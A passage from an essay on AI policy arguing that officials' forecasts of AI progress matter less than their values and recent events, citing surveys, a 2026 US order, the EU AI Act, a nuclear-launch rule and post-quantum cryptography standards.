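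Industry pressure changed the content of the American order of June 2026 far more than its date. It cut the government's maximum access from 90 days to 30 but delayed the signing by less than two weeks. Neither change suggests that officials expected slow AI progress. According to NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access*, they were weighing the need to get ahead of AI's disruptive effects against the wish to regulate companies lightly.

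Fear of losing a race to China is even stronger evidence against the idea that officials wait because they expect slow progress. A politician who thought AGI was 50 years away would have little reason to worry about which country got there first. At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" (U.S. Congress, 2025). In response, he proposed banning the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models. Sacks argued that the United States had to clear away regulation to win, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. People who expect fast progress can therefore want more rules for foreign companies and fewer for American ones.

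Hatz and colleagues' survey gives clearer evidence that officials' expectations of AI alone don't determine which policies they support. Democratic and Republican officials had similar views of most of AI's risks and benefits but disagreed about what to do. In 2023, 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought the government should regulate AI, and the gap had been wider in 2022.

The strongest evidence that misjudging the pace of AI progress matters comes from the same survey, in which overall support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves, and support among Republicans rose from 43% to 68%. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though other events may have contributed. Officials who had foreseen it in 2022 would have had less reason to change their minds in 2023. The shift suggests that many policymakers respond to what AI has already done rather than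 to forecasts.

People who agree about the pace of AI progress can still disagree about what to do. Most of the national-security specialists expected human-level AI within ten years, but some wanted the United States to win the competition and others wanted to put resources into arms control. A new forecast would not settle that argument, because both sides already expect fast progress.

Governments have sometimes acted before a capability caused harm. The EU proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT, although the text later needed a new chapter because it was written so early. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a rule that would stop AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The rule isn't law yet, but the committee didn't need to forecast when AI would be able to make such decisions. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 96% of respondents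 agreed with the principle.

A measure can also be ready in time because it was prepared for another danger. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses don't affect newer American standards, which the government had developed to withstand quantum computers. Officials could therefore tell the most sensitive networks to switch sooner, and The Record reported that the National Security Agency did so that week. The standards took about eight years to develop, so if the government had started only when AI found the weaknesses, they would not have been ready until the 2030s.
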